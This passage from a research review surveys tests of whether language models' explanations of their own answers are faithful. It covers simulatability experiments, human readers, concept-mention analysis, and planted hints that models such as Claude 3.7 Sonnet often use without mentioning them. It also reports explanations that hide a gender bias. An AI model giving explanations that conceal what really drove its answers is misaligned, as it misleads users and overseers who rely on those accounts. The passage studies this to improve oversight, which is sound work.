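| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations from all 18 models helped. Very small models did worst, but above a modest size the gains showed no clear trend with size, and Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain. The large commercial models in the table date from the end of 2025.

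Part of the gain is due to the readers themselves. Without an explanation, they wrongly predicted a changed answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model kept its answer, depending on the reader. With the explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%. The two strongest readers gained about 5 percentage points in accuracy, while the three weaker ones gained 11 or 12.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much by replacing each one with an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the normalized gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across five families, a model's own explanation was better by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is statistically clear, but explanations from other families achieved between 88% and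 95% of the same gain, so another language model could have told the readers most of what they learned.

Some explanations also failed in ways the averages don't show. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places. Across all the moral dilemmas, the normalized gain was only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for a diabetes dataset. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, meaning that the explanations made the readers' predictions worse.

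This test goes further than masks because it can give a patient a different age or test result. But almost everything it changes is a column that every record already contains, so if an explanation mentioned an infection, the test could not check whether that was right. The gain also shrank as the changed inputs moved further from the original, which suggests that covering a much wider set of scenarios would be difficult.

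### Human readers

People gain less from explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to general-knowledge questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

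When language models acted as the readers, the average gain was about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. Their predictions matched those of the human readers only about 60% of the time, on questions where guesses would often match anyway. Results from language models may therefore be a poor guide to how useful an explanation is to a doctor.

Hong and Roth also compared seven ways of changing the question. One adds background facts, as when "Is this animal a good pet?" becomes a question about a large wild tiger. This is close to the universal setting, because the new question contains something the original did not. Human accuracy on these questions rose from 76% to 82%, the largest gain of the seven. On questions that GPT-3.5 wrote, accuracy fell from 56% to 54%. With 100 predictions of each kind, these differences could easily be due to chance.

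The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and misled them when it was persuasive but irrelevant. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that the model would answer that police officers are in danger.

### Which concepts the explanation mentions

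*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares the concepts that a model mentions with the concepts that affect its answers, rather than asking a reader to make predictions. In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the candidates swapped genders and nothing else changed, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character but never gender.

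Their method has four steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
2. The effect of a concept is the average distance between the model's answers to the rewritten questions and to the original. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same proportions.
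3. The effect that the explanations imply is the share of them that present the concept as a reason, averaged over the original and rewritten questions.
4. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in the question.

For gender in the nursing example, the divergence is

$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.26}+0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.74}\approx 0.42,$$

while the implied effect is 0. A model whose explanations are faithful would mention gender often, because it matters.

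Matton and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, all three models' explanations hid the influence of safety measures, which may have led the models to avoid answering. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answers. Mayne and colleagues cite this work as a case in which faithfulness got worse with model size. They also object that the method changes only one concept at a time, and that it produced medically impossible patients when they applied it to breast cancer records.

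This test treats concepts more directly than the others do. But the concepts must already appear in the question, so it wouldn't detect a missing "very". It also counts mentions regardless of direction, so an explanation that cites age against a candidate scores the same as one that cites it in the candidate's favour. And because the third step averages over versions of the question, the test can't detect inconsistency between them. A concept that the model always mentions in one version and never in the other gets the same 50% as one that it mentions half the time in both.

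### Planted hints

In a 2025 study of reasoning models, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted the influence in advance by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 left it out more often than not. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another experiment, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, but that experiment used only one kind of hint.

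Such a test needs a control, because a model could get a perfect score by always attributing its answer to the hint. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) include cases in which the model would have given the same answer without the hint. They asked two Qwen models why they had given an answer, before and after training them to explain their own behaviour. The table shows how often each model attributed its answer to the hint.

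| Model | User's opinion, hint mattered | User's opinion, hint didn't matter | Exam question, hint mattered | Exam question, hint didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |

After training, the small model attributed its answers to the hint far more often, but it could not distinguish cases where the hint had mattered from cases where it had not. Only the large model learned to do this, and it still made mistakes.

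The test removes the hint, which is part of the input, so it is a check within the global setting. It covers one feature that the experimenter already knows about. It is still informative, because a model that doesn't report the influence of something in the input is unlikely to report the effect that something absent would have had.

### Unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations

Karvonen and colleagues also built a much broader test. Their program runs a model many times on real user conversations, and a second language model looks for surprising behaviour. It then tries to find the cause by editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.

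In one case, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code that contained a function randomNum(max, min). The model usually got the range of the function's results wrong. Changing the names of the two parameters, which makes no difference to what the code does, had these effects:

| Names of the two parameters | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
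| a, min | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

The program's explanation is that a pair of parameter names suggesting an upper and a lower limit misleads the model. The edits used to test this are probably the nearest thing in the literature to a test of universal consistency, because the explanation uses a concept that is not on any list of features, and the edits vary it with words such as "upper" that were not in the original prompt. But they cover variations on only one prompt, and nobody checked whether the program would reach the same explanation if it started from the version with "upper" and "lower". The explanation also doesn't account for the drop in the error rate from 87% to 43% when the user asked the model to look for bugs. A reader who considered only the names would have expected no change, but the program still counted this result as evidence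 that the names were the main cause.

The measured effects of such edits then provided the questions for a simulatability test, in which a reader model saw a conversation and had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Before any special training, the two Qwen models' explanations helped none of the five readers, which ranged from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. After training, the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

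This contrasts with the positive results of Mayne and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the tasks differ. When a model classifies a patient from ten listed facts, there are few possible reasons for its answer, and most are in the question, whereas a strange mistake in a long conversation could be caused by almost anything.

Tools that read a network's activations did no better. Karvonen and colleagues tried three, including sparse autoencoders, and none improved the predictions of a reader who already had the conversation. The tools usually detected both the concept that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but not the link between them. One tool describes activations in words, and its descriptions explicitly stated that the concept caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases in which the edit mattered. A surrogate consists of such links, so a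 list of active concepts alone is not an explanation in Zhang and colleagues' sense.

Models did improve when Karvonen and colleagues trained them on a simpler task, answering yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes to almost every question about a planted hint. After training, when the hint was a user's opinion, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where removing the hint would have changed its answer and in 9% of those where it wouldn't. On exam questions, the figures were 83% and 53%. The models also improved on edits to ordinary conversations that had not been part of the training.

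This modestly supports the conjecture that large language models can help with universal consistency, since a user could ask about any word or concept. It doesn't show that the models introspect, because a different model trained on the same examples predicted their behaviour just as well. The user also has to think of an edit before asking about it, so the method doesn't help someone who doesn't know that the parameter names matter.
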